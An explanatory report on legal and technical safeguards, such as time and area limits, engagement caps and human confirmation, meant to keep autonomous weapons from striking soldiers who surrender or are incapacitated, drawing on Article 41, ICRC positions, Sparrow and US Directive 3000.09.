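# Safeguards to protect surrendering and incapacitated people from autonomous weapons

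## Who is protected and when a safeguard can act

The law of war forbids attacking enemy soldiers who are hors de combat (French for "out of the fight"). This covers soldiers who have surrendered, fallen into enemy hands, or become unable to defend themselves because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. Once activated, autonomous weapons select and strike targets without further human intervention. This makes the rule harder to follow, because a person's status can change between the last human decision and the strike. The proposed safeguards aim to detect that change in time or make it less likely to matter.

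Suppose an armed drone, searching an area on its own, matches a soldier's shape and rifle to its stored description of a target and turns towards him. He hears it, drops the rifle and raises his hands. The law protects him from that moment, but the drone will reach him in a few seconds unless something stops it, and nobody is watching its camera.

### Article 41

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, protects soldiers who are hors de combat (out of the fight). A person is hors de combat if he is in the power of the enemy, if he clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or if unconsciousness, wounds or sickness have made him incapable of defending himself. In every case he must also abstain from hostile acts and not try to escape.

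No treaty lists the gestures that count as surrender. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, found that many military manuals accept laying down weapons and raising the hands, but that states disagree about the white flag, which some read only as a request to talk. In a 2008 case about a man shot during the Hungarian uprising of 1956, the European Court of Human Rights held that a person who is surrendering must at least raise their hands. The man had hidden a pistol and drew it during a quarrel with an officer, so the court was not convinced that he had laid down his arms.

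People can also lose protection. A prisoner loses it by reaching for a grenade and, under New Zealand's military manual, which Jasutis and colleagues cite, by trying to send a radio message or destroy codes. A safeguard therefore has to account for people losing protection as well as gaining it.

A wound protects a soldier only if it leaves him unable to defend himself. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article that defends autonomous weapons against their legal critics, stresses that a badly hurt soldier who keeps fighting remains a lawful target. Whether he can still defend himself is difficult to judge from the air, since a man lying still may be unconscious, dead or taking aim. The rule also protects people in the enemy's power. Prisoners are the obvious case, but much of its use comes before anyone reaches a prison camp. Michael Cottier, in a legal commentary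 that the Case Matrix Network quotes, describes the rule as filling the gap between when a soldier leaves the fight and when he gains a more secure status.

Article 41 protects a person whom the attacker knows to be hors de combat, and also one who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. An attacker who fails to see a soldier's raised hands still breaks the rule if he should have seen them. But Umbrello and Wood (2021) point out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that the Protocol makes such an attack a war crime only if the attacker knew of the person's status. A machine that cannot recognize surrender could therefore kill surrendering soldiers in breach of the treaty without anyone committing a war crime as the treaty defines it.

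An attacker's duty to recognise that someone is protected depends largely on the words "in the circumstances", which *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* ties to what the attacker could reasonably know. The law requires less of a helicopter crew than of infantry clearing a trench, because the infantry can hear screams and look at a man before firing. On this reading, how much an autonomous weapon must recognise depends on its distance and the quality of its sensors. This has the awkward result that a system with a worse camera has a lighter duty. The article responds that some missions will not justify the risks of a limited system, and that proportionality sets the outer limit. But the Protocol's proportionality rule, as worded, weighs harm to civilians, not to surrendering soldiers.

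The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, closes this gap by moving the moment of judgement to when a human activates the weapon. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, holds that the attack begins at that point. The user must then be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, allowing for foreseeable changes before impact. On this view, a commander who sends a weapon that cannot detect raised hands to a place where people may well surrender cannot later use that limitation as an excuse. The ICRC acknowledges that others date the start of an attack differently, but its reading fits "should be recognized" better because the attacker chose the sensor.

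Under the United States' law of war manual, an offer of surrender protects a soldier only if the other side can feasibly accept it, meaning that it is practical and safe to take the soldier into custody. The standard example is an anti-aircraft crew that fires on one aircraft and raises its hands seconds before a second one attacks. Jasutis and colleagues reject this condition because Article 41 does not contain it, and they argue that protection starts once the intention to surrender is clear. A drone cannot take prisoners, so on the American reading a soldier who surrenders to one far from any infantry might have no protection.

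Article 40 of the Protocol separately forbids ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this, or fighting on that basis.

### Protection that depends on the weapon

Umbrello and Wood take the contextual reading of Article 41 much further, arguing that a soldier's status depends on what he and his enemy can do to each other. The same soldier may therefore be protected from one weapon but a lawful target for another. The official commentary on the Protocol says that a defenceless enemy is hors de combat even if he has not laid down his arms. Taken literally, that would rule out many artillery and air strikes, which are meant to hit people who cannot hit back. Umbrello and Wood therefore replace "defenceless" with "powerless", by which they mean that a soldier is hors de combat when he can harm neither his attacker nor anyone else.

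In Umbrello and Wood's main example, Coalition tanks in the First Gulf War meet an Iraqi platoon alone in the desert. The Iraqis have small arms that have no effect on the tanks, and no visible radio. Umbrello and Wood hold that these men are hors de combat, even though they are healthy and armed. The tank crews may drive past them, disarm them or capture them, but may not simply open fire. If Coalition foot soldiers accompanied the tanks, the Iraqis would be even more outmatched, but they would become lawful targets because they could kill someone.

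The same reversal happens with an autonomous Reaper, a large armed drone. If it is sent alone to strike an insurgent leader and passes over a company of fighters who cannot harm it, it should arguably not attack them. If it is covering a team of Navy SEALs on the ground, it may attack them. Umbrello and Wood conclude that no single test can serve all autonomous weapons. A light drone and a heavily armoured assault vehicle need different tests, and commanders must be able to change the test as friendly troops arrive or control of a city district shifts. They claim only that the law requires such fine distinctions, and they thought the technology of 2021 could not make them.

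There are good reasons to doubt that this describes current law. Armies can lawfully bomb supply trains far behind the front, full of soldiers who can't harm anyone that day. Umbrello and Wood admit that they have no direct reply to this case, but they argue that existing law is also incoherent, because it protects a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in his barracks. They also concede that the argument fails if the tank crews have any doubt about the Iraqis' weakness, and that reasonable people may deny that the platoon is hors de combat, since it could ambush a supply convoy the next morning.

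Whether a wounded man can defend himself depends partly on who or what he faces. A man who has lost his rifle but still holds a knife is a danger to an infantryman bending over him, but not to a drone fifty metres away. An uncrewed weapon with no friendly troops nearby also risks only itself by waiting, so its designers could make it hold fire in cases where a frightened soldier would shoot.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

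An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. UN documents usually add "lethal" and shorten the name to LAWS. The ICRC describes a weapon whose sensors measure things such as heat, shape or movement, and which applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description of what to hit. The user therefore does not know exactly whom or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. The weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence, and even a landmine fits the definition.

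An autonomous weapon applies force without a human first evaluating the sensor data, according to a 2019 policy note by Article 36, a British organisation that works for public scrutiny of weapons and shares its name with another article of the Protocol. This is the decisive difference from a remotely piloted drone. The pilot of an FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small aircraft often used as a one-way weapon, watches its camera feed and decides whom to hit. If the soldier at the edge of the wood raises his hands, the pilot at least has a chance to see it.

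With some munitions, a pilot marks a particular person or vehicle, and software keeps the munition pointed at that target for the rest of the flight. Locking on to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous under the ICRC's definition, because a person selected the target. This distinction may make little difference to someone trying to surrender. If the video link drops after lock-on, nobody is watching as the munition flies its last few hundred metres, and a soldier's raised hands have no more effect than they would on a fully autonomous weapon. Safeguards for the end of an attack are therefore relevant to both kinds of weapon.

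### How far weapons already choose people

Most autonomous weapons in service attack objects rather than people. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with a human supervisor who can intervene. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, which disagrees with the ICRC on most points, also finds that the vast majority target equipment. The ICRC cites this record in support of its proposed ban on anti-personnel systems.

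In reports from 2026, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a test in which quadcopters flew to the front line in Ukraine and switched on an AI mode called "Terminator", meant to find and attack any target in a set area. Piloted drones sent to inspect the result found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) places the test near Bakhmut. Toggweiler's *Ukraine* dates it two years earlier and adds that a truck was destroyed.

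All these reports go back to one manufacturer's account, and the deaths were inferred from what the inspection drones found. Kokhanovskyi called it a test that never went into wider use, according to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026). A Ukrainian commander cited by InternetUA said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions. Still, the episode is plausible, and the instruction matters because when a weapon is set to attack any target in an area, the safety of a man with his hands up depends entirely on how the software defines a target.

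In the best-known Russian case, a small winged drone tried to reach a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and crashed into a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the remains of this drone and others and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) adds that the drone ran on an Nvidia minicomputer that is not sold in Russia but is available from resellers. If the investigators are right, a machine chose a building or a vehicle, not a person, and people died nearby. That is grave, but it is weaker evidence of machines selecting people than the headlines suggest.

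The public record supports one credible trial, and no routine use, of weapons that pick out people without human approval. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign paper, goes further and states without qualification that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine. A developer could, however, turn some existing targeting software into an autonomous weapon just by removing the pilot's approval. Vasyl Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda on Ukrainian forces quotes praise for software of this kind, which spots a target from a kilometre away, before the human can see it, and draws a box around it.

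### The stages of an attack

Each safeguard works only at a particular point in an attack. The table divides an attack by an autonomous weapon into six stages. An "engagement" is one use of force against one selected target.

| Stage | What happens | Safeguards that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Commanders choose the weapon, the area and the target profile | Limits on time, area and number of engagements; narrower target rules |
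| Launch | Someone activates the weapon | A last check that those limits still suit the situation |
| Search | Sensors scan the area for a match | Machine-readable surrender signals; hold-fire default (the weapon withholds force at signs of surrender or incapacity until the doubt is resolved) |
| Selection | The software settles on one person | Human confirmation (a person approves this particular engagement); hold-fire default |
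| Terminal phase | The munition closes in during the last seconds | Re-verification (a fresh check that the target is still lawful); abort or wave-off (diverting, disarming or recalling the munition) |
| Aftermath | Survivors lie wounded or give up, and the weapon or another one may search again | Bars on further strikes against the wounded; alerts to nearby forces; custody |

The soldier at the edge of the wood dropped his rifle when the drone was already in the terminal phase of its attack. The limits set by the planners could no longer protect him, and a human who confirmed the target ten seconds earlier would have been right at the time. Only re-verifying the target and then aborting the attack could save him. If he had raised his hands while the drone was still searching, a hold-fire default might have been enough.

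The stages also differ in length from weapon to weapon. A loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it hits its target, may search for most of its flight, during which people below may surrender or collapse. A munition locked on to a target before launch hardly searches. A weapon that can fire several times goes back to searching after each engagement, while the people it has just wounded are still in view.

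If the ICRC is right that the attack begins at activation, the user makes the legal judgement at launch, when they know least about who will be hit. Every later safeguard is then a way to correct that judgement and to enable the attacker to fulfil the duty to cancel an attack that has become unlawful.

### Five questions for every safeguard

Safeguards differ in what they need to sense. A time limit needs only a clock. A hold-fire default has to detect raised hands, and protecting unconscious people requires distinguishing someone who has collapsed from someone taking cover. Experts disagree about how well machines can make these distinctions. The ICRC warns that a soldier laying down a rifle and one about to shoulder it could look alike in sensor data. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that machines can reliably recognise the standard gestures of surrender, and that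 some existing platforms already do. Even if that is correct, surrender is only one of the three grounds for protection in Article 41.

A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers its last 100 metres in five seconds. Any check in the terminal phase has to detect a change in the person's status, classify it and turn the munition away in that time. If a person makes the check, the video also has to reach them and their answer has to travel back.

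Jamming, which is common at the front and is one of the reasons armies want autonomy, can cut the communications link between a weapon and its operator. A safeguard that relies on a distant operator may then stop working just when the weapon is acting alone, unless its designers have decided beforehand whether the weapon should strike or hold fire when the link is lost.

Safeguards differ in which wrongful strikes (those that hit a protected person) they could prevent. Some help only people who can still signal, and others help only people wounded by an earlier blast.

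Besides expense and lost speed, the main military drawback of a safeguard is the needless hold, in which the weapon spares a lawful target. Enemies will try to cause such holds, although the Protocol forbids feigning surrender or wounds in order to kill, injure or capture. Jasutis and colleagues describe at least two ambushes in the 2003 Iraq war in which Iraqis pretended to surrender and then fired on approaching US Marines. Afterwards, American soldiers became far more likely to shoot Iraqis who did not behave correctly while surrendering. When a fake surrender fools an uncrewed weapon, the immediate loss is often a missed target or a drone, but any troops relying on that weapon for cover may suffer much greater losses.

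## Limits on time, area and number of engagements

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon relies on what somebody last saw of the people it may strike. If a scout drone films a trench at noon and the weapon strikes at six in the evening, the soldiers there have had six hours in which to surrender or collapse from their wounds, compared with five minutes if it strikes at five past twelve. Limits on time and area shorten the gap between the last human observation and the strike. A cap on the number of engagements restricts how many people the weapon can hit if the commander's information is out of date.

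The gap between the last human check and the strike can begin well before launch. A munition with a ten-minute timer, launched using a two-hour-old picture, may strike someone whom no human has checked for two hours and ten minutes. A time limit that starts at activation covers only the last ten minutes, so planners also need a limit on the age of the picture.

A time limit is a period the user sets at launch. When it ends, the weapon stops attacking and returns, lands, disarms or destroys itself. An area limit is a boundary on a map, and the weapon does not attack anything outside it, even if it matches the target profile. A smaller area contains fewer people who could trigger a strike and is easier to check just before launch, when an operator can look over a single tree line but not ten kilometres of front. An engagement limit disables the weapon after a set number of strikes, such as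 two, even if time remains.

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) class limits on time and area as controls on a weapon's "parameters of use", alongside restrictions on its targets and effects. They also propose human supervision and controls on the environment, such as keeping civilians out. They see it as an advantage that none of these measures depends on a particular technology. A timer, for example, works the same way whether the weapon finds its targets with a simple heat sensor or a neural network.

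The ICRC wants a treaty to limit duration, area and the number of engagements, and drafts in the UN expert group also limit duration and area. But the ICRC proposes its limits for weapons that attack objects, since it would ban those that target people. Anyone who relies on these limits to protect surrendering soldiers therefore expects more from them than the ICRC does.

### Tight and long leashes

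In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) argues that whether it is ethical to use an autonomous weapon that cannot reliably recognise surrender depends on how much the weapon can do between release and impact. A weapon on a "tight leash" is fast or travels only a short distance, and it chooses among a few targets that somebody is watching at launch. The person who launches it can check that none of them is surrendering, so the weapon does not have to. A weapon on a "long leash" travels or waits for a long time, or has wide freedom to choose its targets. Sparrow's example is an uncrewed submarine with orders to attack all military shipping in a large area.

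Sparrow uses the example of a torpedo that nobody can recall to show that a weapon under tight limits can be acceptable. At maximum range, the American Mk 48 may run for up to about 40 minutes, and several other countries' heavy torpedoes for about 30. The target ship's crew could surrender in that time. Sparrow thinks that sinking the ship would then be a tragedy but not a war crime, provided that it was a lawful target at launch and its crew had given no sign of wishing to surrender. In Sparrow's view, the person who fired bears no moral responsibility for the outcome, and the torpedo's inability to detect a surrender is not an ethical problem.

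The torpedo is tightly constrained mainly because a human looked at the ship and chose it. The time limit matters less, since 40 minutes is longer than many small drones can stay in the air. A drone released for five minutes over a wood that nobody has inspected operates for much less time, but no human has judged whether anyone in the wood is still fighting. The example also applies poorly to infantry, because a soldier who hears a drone can drop his rifle at once, while a warship is unlikely to surrender during a torpedo's run.

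Someone who favours looser limits could argue that the same principle applies under them: whoever authorises a launch is responsible for it, and may go ahead if the chance of striking someone who has surrendered is below some reasonable threshold. That chance depends on how often the weapon fails to recognise surrender and how likely its targets are to have surrendered since launch. Sparrow has two objections to relying on an estimate of this chance.

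Sparrow first doubts that the estimate counts as a reasonable precaution. Attackers may owe precautions to each person whose life is at stake, not just a general effort to keep wrongful deaths low. A commander may correctly estimate that only two in a hundred soldiers in the area will have surrendered, but nobody will have considered whether the particular soldier under attack is one of them. Sparrow leaves open whether attackers owe this duty to each individual. If they do, it would also count against much long-range artillery fire, which gunners aim at positions without seeing the people there, and few armies would accept that.

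Sparrow's other objection is that loose limits on time, area and number of engagements may amount to denying quarter, which Article 40 of Additional Protocol I forbids. Soldiers facing a weapon that cannot recognise surrender may have no way to give up, and the commander knew this, or should have known it, at launch. A commander who sincerely wishes the weapon were better has not broken the rule if it forbids only a deliberate refusal of all surrenders, but has broken it if it obliges armies to keep surrender possible. Sparrow points out that armies do not normally have to offer an enemy the chance to surrender before attacking, which favours the narrower reading. The ICRC leans towards the wider one, holding that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity against people may violate the rule, above all in swarms or in large numbers, because the user could expect many strikes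 on people already out of the fight.

Sparrow ends undecided. He can imagine accepting loose limits if the risk is low enough, but he still has the intuition that it is wrong to launch a weapon that might hit a target months later whether or not it has surrendered.

### How the risk grows with time

A simple calculation with an invented rate can illustrate how fast the last look loses its value. If each soldier still fighting becomes protected, through surrender or wounds, at a constant rate of 0.1 an hour, the chance that a given soldier has become protected t hours after the last look is 1 - e^(-0.1t). This is about 0.8% after five minutes and 45% after six hours.

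Sparrow explains that the real risk need not keep rising in this way, because captors eventually take surrendered soldiers into custody and the weapon can no longer find them on the battlefield. Suppose, again for illustration, that troops or medics collect protected people at a rate of 0.5 an hour, or after two hours on average. The people still in the area are then either fighting or waiting for collection. The protected share rises at first and levels off at 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 20%.

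| Time since the last look | Chance that a given soldier is protected, if nobody collects anyone | Protected share of those still there, if collection takes two hours on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 15 minutes | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| 40 minutes | 6.4% | 5.5% |
| 6 hours | 45% | 19% |
| 24 hours | 91% | 20% |

In the first hour, collecting people who have surrendered or been wounded makes little difference, and only a short time limit keeps the risk down. After six hours, collection makes a large difference, but only if somebody can come for them. A soldier who surrenders to a drone many kilometres from the nearest enemy infantry may wait indefinitely, and a wounded man between the lines may lie there for days. The middle column is a closer estimate of the risk to them. The weapons that can search for longest are also the most likely to operate where nobody can collect prisoners.

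Existing loitering munitions cover much of the range in this table. The original Switchblade 300, an American munition that fits in a backpack, can fly for about 15 minutes, and the larger Switchblade 600 for about 40. Israel's Harop can fly for six hours or more. These endurance figures do not imply that any of the three finds and attacks people on its own. They do suggest that a time limit would change little for the smallest munitions, whose batteries already limit their flight time, but a great deal for the largest.

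The constant rate is the least realistic part of the model. Soldiers often surrender together when a position collapses, and one explosion can wound several fighters at once. If the rate jumps to 6 an hour just after a blast, a given survivor has a 39% chance of becoming protected within the next five minutes. A time limit that suits a quiet sector would be far too long in the minutes after a blast.

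### Capping the number of engagements

A cap on engagements limits how many errors a weapon can make but does not change the chance of error in each strike. Under the invented figures above, with collection, a weapon that cannot recognise surrender and strikes ten people at the six-hour mark would hit about two protected people on average, compared with about 0.2 if it were capped at one strike.

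A cap on the number of engagements is effective only if it covers a whole operation. Each loitering munition can carry out only one engagement, but a unit can launch fifty of them. The ICRC therefore recommends limiting the number of strikes in a single operation. A rule against hitting the same person twice is a separate safeguard, meant to protect people the weapon has already wounded.

States have already agreed on one numerical limit of this kind. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter smaller explosives over an area. A weapon can be exempt if it has fewer than ten of these submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single target object and fitted with electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. The exemption was meant to prevent indiscriminate effects across an area and was not written with surrender in mind, but anyone can check the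 limit by counting the submunitions.

How much a cap on engagements achieves, legally or morally, depends on what counts as an attack. Sparrow argues that if an autonomous weapon is a weapon like any other, launching it is most naturally an attack on every unit it might strike. On this view, the chance of attacking someone who has surrendered grows with the number of people who fit the targeting criteria, including those who enter the area after launch, however few the weapon hits. A cap would not reduce that chance, but a smaller area or a shorter search would. The ICRC treats each selection and strike as a separate attack, so a cap does reduce the number of attacks as it counts them. The ICRC's approach better reflects the danger to someone surrendering, who is safer if the weapon has no strikes left.

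### Directive 3000.09

American policy already contains a version of the limits on time and area. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires enough testing to give confidence that weapons complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" that commanders and operators intend. A system that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

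Senior officials have to verify that a design meets this requirement before formal development begins. Under the directive, the only weapons exempt from this review are semi-autonomous weapons, which engage targets that an operator has selected, and weapons used against equipment. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets therefore needs the review unless the deputy secretary of defense waives it for urgent military need.

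The semi-autonomous category comes close to Sparrow's tight leash. It includes "fire and forget" missiles, as long as crews use tactics that make it likely only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. An operator may select a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model.

The clause on time and area is a weak safeguard for people who surrender because it sets no numerical limit on minutes, kilometres or strikes. The limit depends on what the commander intends, so a six-hour search over a wide area complies if the commander intended it.

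Protection also depends on whether the weapon terminates the engagement or requests input from the operator. If jamming has cut the link, the weapon cannot request input and has to terminate, which is safer for anyone surrendering below. If the link works, the operator can let the engagement continue, and the clause does not require the operator to check the target again first. An operator who checks only the battery before granting another thirty minutes learns nothing about the people in the trench. The request for input would protect them only if it came with current video and the operator had time to watch it.

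The wording quoted here may already be out of date. As of March 2026, the directive had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *Defining Autonomy*, by the think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. In a letter to the defense secretary that month, US Senator Gallego (2026) raised concerns that a rapid rewrite could compress testing or curtail human judgement. He credited the existing directive with ensuring that these weapons are "geographically delimited in use" and that people can terminate them. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

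Congress could write parts of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026. The bill would codify the review process, require ways for operators to intervene or terminate, and set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the repository recorded strikes on people who had surrendered or collapsed, measured rates could begin to replace the invented ones in the table above.

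### What landmines show about timers

States have more experience with timers on mines than on any other weapon that works without an operator. A 1907 treaty prohibited free-floating naval contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour.

Amended Protocol II to the CCW, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, set much more detailed requirements in 1996. They apply, among others, to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. At least 90% of activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, for example when its battery runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

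The timer in a mine measures the time since someone laid or scattered it, and cannot detect whether the front has moved, whether the war is over, or whether the person approaching is attacking or trying to surrender. It mainly protects people who come later, many of them civilians, when the mine no longer has a military purpose. It does not help a soldier who tries to surrender across the minefield while the mines are still active. Most states soon decided that such restrictions were not enough for anti-personnel mines, and in 1997 they agreed on a treaty banning them.

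Critics of autonomous weapons can cite that history as evidence that states tried timers and found them inadequate. Supporters can reply, as Sparrow expects them to, that modern anti-tank mines and tethered naval mines are good at telling military from civilian targets, and remain lawful although they cannot recognise surrender. Sparrow doubts that this comparison settles the argument. The comparison also somewhat understates the usefulness of timers. Armies lay mines to block ground for days or weeks, so the timers have to run that long, but a drone's timer can run for only minutes, and over that time what a person last saw still has some value.

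Experience with mines shows that self-deactivation mechanisms need a backup. For autonomous weapons that a user cannot monitor and switch off, the ICRC wants an effective way for the weapon to self-destruct or self-neutralise, and a second device that deactivates it if the first fails. The weapon should stop functioning once it no longer serves the military purpose of the launch. A timer can only approximate this, since enemy troops may surrender two minutes into a thirty-minute flight. The ICRC adds that fitting these devices does not in itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. Designers must also ensure that the warhead is safe when time runs out, or a drone that lands intact will endanger whoever finds it.

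### Costs and gaps

Limits on time and number of engagements need only a clock and a counter, which are cheap, work in the dark and under jamming, and do not depend on interpreting what a human body is doing. These limits are the easiest safeguards against wrongful strikes to build and test. Area limits are a little harder because the weapon has to determine its location, and an enemy can jam or fake the satellite signals that many drones use to navigate.

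A short time limit keeps the weapon from reaching some targets. Sparrow observes that much of the appeal of autonomous weapons is that they could wait for a long time and attack targets that nobody had picked out at launch. A five-minute limit removes most of that appeal. The crew must launch from close to the enemy, at greater risk to themselves, or somebody else must find the target first. Commanders will therefore be tempted to set generous limits, and a policy that lets them choose the figure according to their intentions does little to stop them. A fixed maximum for the time since a person last looked would be harder to stretch, though it would need to differ between a trench where the defence is collapsing and a ship at sea.

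Even strict limits help only people who become protected after the time limit expires, outside the permitted area, or after the weapon has used up its strikes. In the illustrative calculation, 0.8% of strikes at the five-minute mark, or eight in every thousand, still hit a protected person. The soldier at the edge of the wood, who drops his rifle when the drone is seconds away, could easily be one of the eight, because the drone is still within its time limit, he is inside the permitted area, and he is its first engagement.

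## Human confirmation before a person is attacked

Human confirmation is a person's approval of a particular engagement, given after the machine proposes the target and before it uses force. The drone at the edge of the wood would find the soldier, send pictures of him to an operator and wait for an answer. If the soldier already had his hands up, the operator could refuse, even though the time and area limits still allowed the attack. Sparrow notes that commentators propose this requirement partly to calm public unease about robots with the power to kill.

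### Levels of human control

Only some forms of human control over a weapon involve anyone looking at the person under attack. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini use a five-level scale of control that they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of experts that wants limits on military robots.

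| Level | Who does what | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | No attack |
| 2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | No attack |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | No attack |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can abort | The attack goes ahead |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks, following goals set at planning or activation | The attack goes ahead |

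Human confirmation before an attack corresponds to level 2 or level 3 of human control. At level 2, the software lists possible targets and the operator has to compare them, while at level 3 the operator only has to approve the target the software has selected. If the level 2 list has only one entry, the operator has nothing to compare, so level 2 becomes level 3.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would make levels 1 and 2 the rule for all weapons. They would allow level 3 for targets that planners have identified in advance, and for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas. Someone on the attacking side could still check whether anyone was hors de combat. They accept level 4 only for defensive systems such as the American Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming missiles and rockets. They reject level 5 unless the limits on time and space are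 so tight that a human has in effect chosen the targets.

Approving a mission does not count as confirmation, because it does not protect a soldier who surrenders afterward. The Dutch government has argued that commanders exercise human control in a "wider loop" when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this may work for a target that planners know exists and can map, but is largely unhelpful for targets that appear during the mission, especially when the weapon loiters.

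Human approval does little to protect a surrendering or incapacitated person if the operator approves only a category of targets, such as armed men in a certain trench, and the software decides who belongs to it. Britain's Brimstone missile could originally search for vehicles by itself inside a box the operator drew on the map. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, this mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person pick out the target with a laser. Brimstone was not built to hunt individual soldiers, but the change shows that an air force was willing to pay to restore human target selection.

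Under supervision with a veto (level 4), the strike goes ahead if the supervisor is distracted or too slow to stop it. This level looks more like confirmation because a person may be watching the same screen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that such supervision depends on vigilance, which research from the 1990s showed to decay over time. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, uses "semi-autonomous" to mean this kind of supervision, but the Pentagon's directive uses the word differently. Because the labels are inconsistent, it is safer to ask what the weapon does when nobody responds.

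### What the reviewer needs

An operator who sees only a marker on a map and a confidence score cannot tell whether anyone is surrendering. Amoroso and Tamburrini want operators to have access to the machine's sources of information in a form people can understand, and an explanation of why the machine proposes the target. When they wrote in 2019, most deep neural networks could provide neither.

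To recognize a surrender, the reviewer needs images of the person more than the system's explanation for targeting him. "Human shape with rifle" accurately describes a soldier who is holding his rifle above his head to give it up. The reviewer needs video, because a still frame may not show whether he is raising the weapon or laying it down. The video should also show the people around him, since a man whose whole section is walking out with its hands up is probably surrendering too. Software that crops the picture tightly around its proposed target removes this evidence.

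A wounded or unconscious soldier may give no signal, but footage from the previous minute might show an explosion throwing him to the ground. If the weapon sends only what its camera sees when it requests confirmation, the reviewer has no more evidence than the weapon's software and has to guess whether the soldier is incapacitated.

The time a reviewer has depends on the weapon's speed and on how many requests arrive at once. A drone that spots a soldier from one kilometre away and flies straight at him at 20 metres a second arrives after 50 seconds. A reviewer who takes ten seconds over each request can handle at most five such drones, and fifty drones attacking together would need ten reviewers who never paused. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, which discusses fighter pilots who supervise armed drones, warns that a pilot in a hurry might overlook one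 wrongly labelled target on a list. A drone that can circle while it waits gives the reviewer more time, but circling drains its battery and loses the element of surprise.

A reviewer also needs the power to refuse an attack without a superior's permission and without proving that the soldier has surrendered. The refusal has to last, because otherwise the software may propose attacking the same man when it sees him from another angle, or another drone may find him. Suppose that each reviewer has a 70% chance of noticing his surrender. If three drones propose attacking him in turn, each to a different reviewer who judges independently, the chance that all three refuse is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. He would probably die, even though each reviewer was fairly good. Drones in the same area therefore have to share each refusal and apply it at least until a person sees him fighting again.

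Confirmation also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. A reviewer who approved an attack after watching clear video of the surrender would have the knowledge that the Protocol requires for a war crime. When a machine attacks alone, there may be nobody with that knowledge. But an army could also give a reviewer two seconds and a blurred image, then blame them for the attack.

### Asking in doubtful cases, or every time

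Armies could reduce the reviewers' workload by having the weapon request approval only when its software has low confidence in a classification. Sparrow objects that this fails in the cases that matter most, because software that wrongly classifies a soldier as not surrendering would detect no uncertainty and send no request. A very cautious setting would send more borderline cases to reviewers, but it would still miss a surrender that the software misclassifies with high confidence, such as an unfamiliar gesture that it classifies as an attack.

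Requiring human approval for every strike on a person would answer one of Sparrow's objections. Sparrow also objects that a weapon that needs approval could not attack when communications were down, or when the fighting moved too fast for people to decide well. Armies want autonomous weapons largely because they can attack in both situations, so requiring approval would remove much of their value.

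The delay caused by human confirmation is easier to accept when the target is a person. Phalanx has to react within seconds to stop a missile from hitting the ship, and a missile cannot surrender. An attacking drone usually has more time, although troops who are about to be overrun do not. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider the delay an advantage because it limits the pace of attacks to human reaction speed and reduces the danger that war will speed up beyond anyone's control. A weapon that needs approval to attack can still fly, search and track without a pilot, so one person can do work that now takes several.

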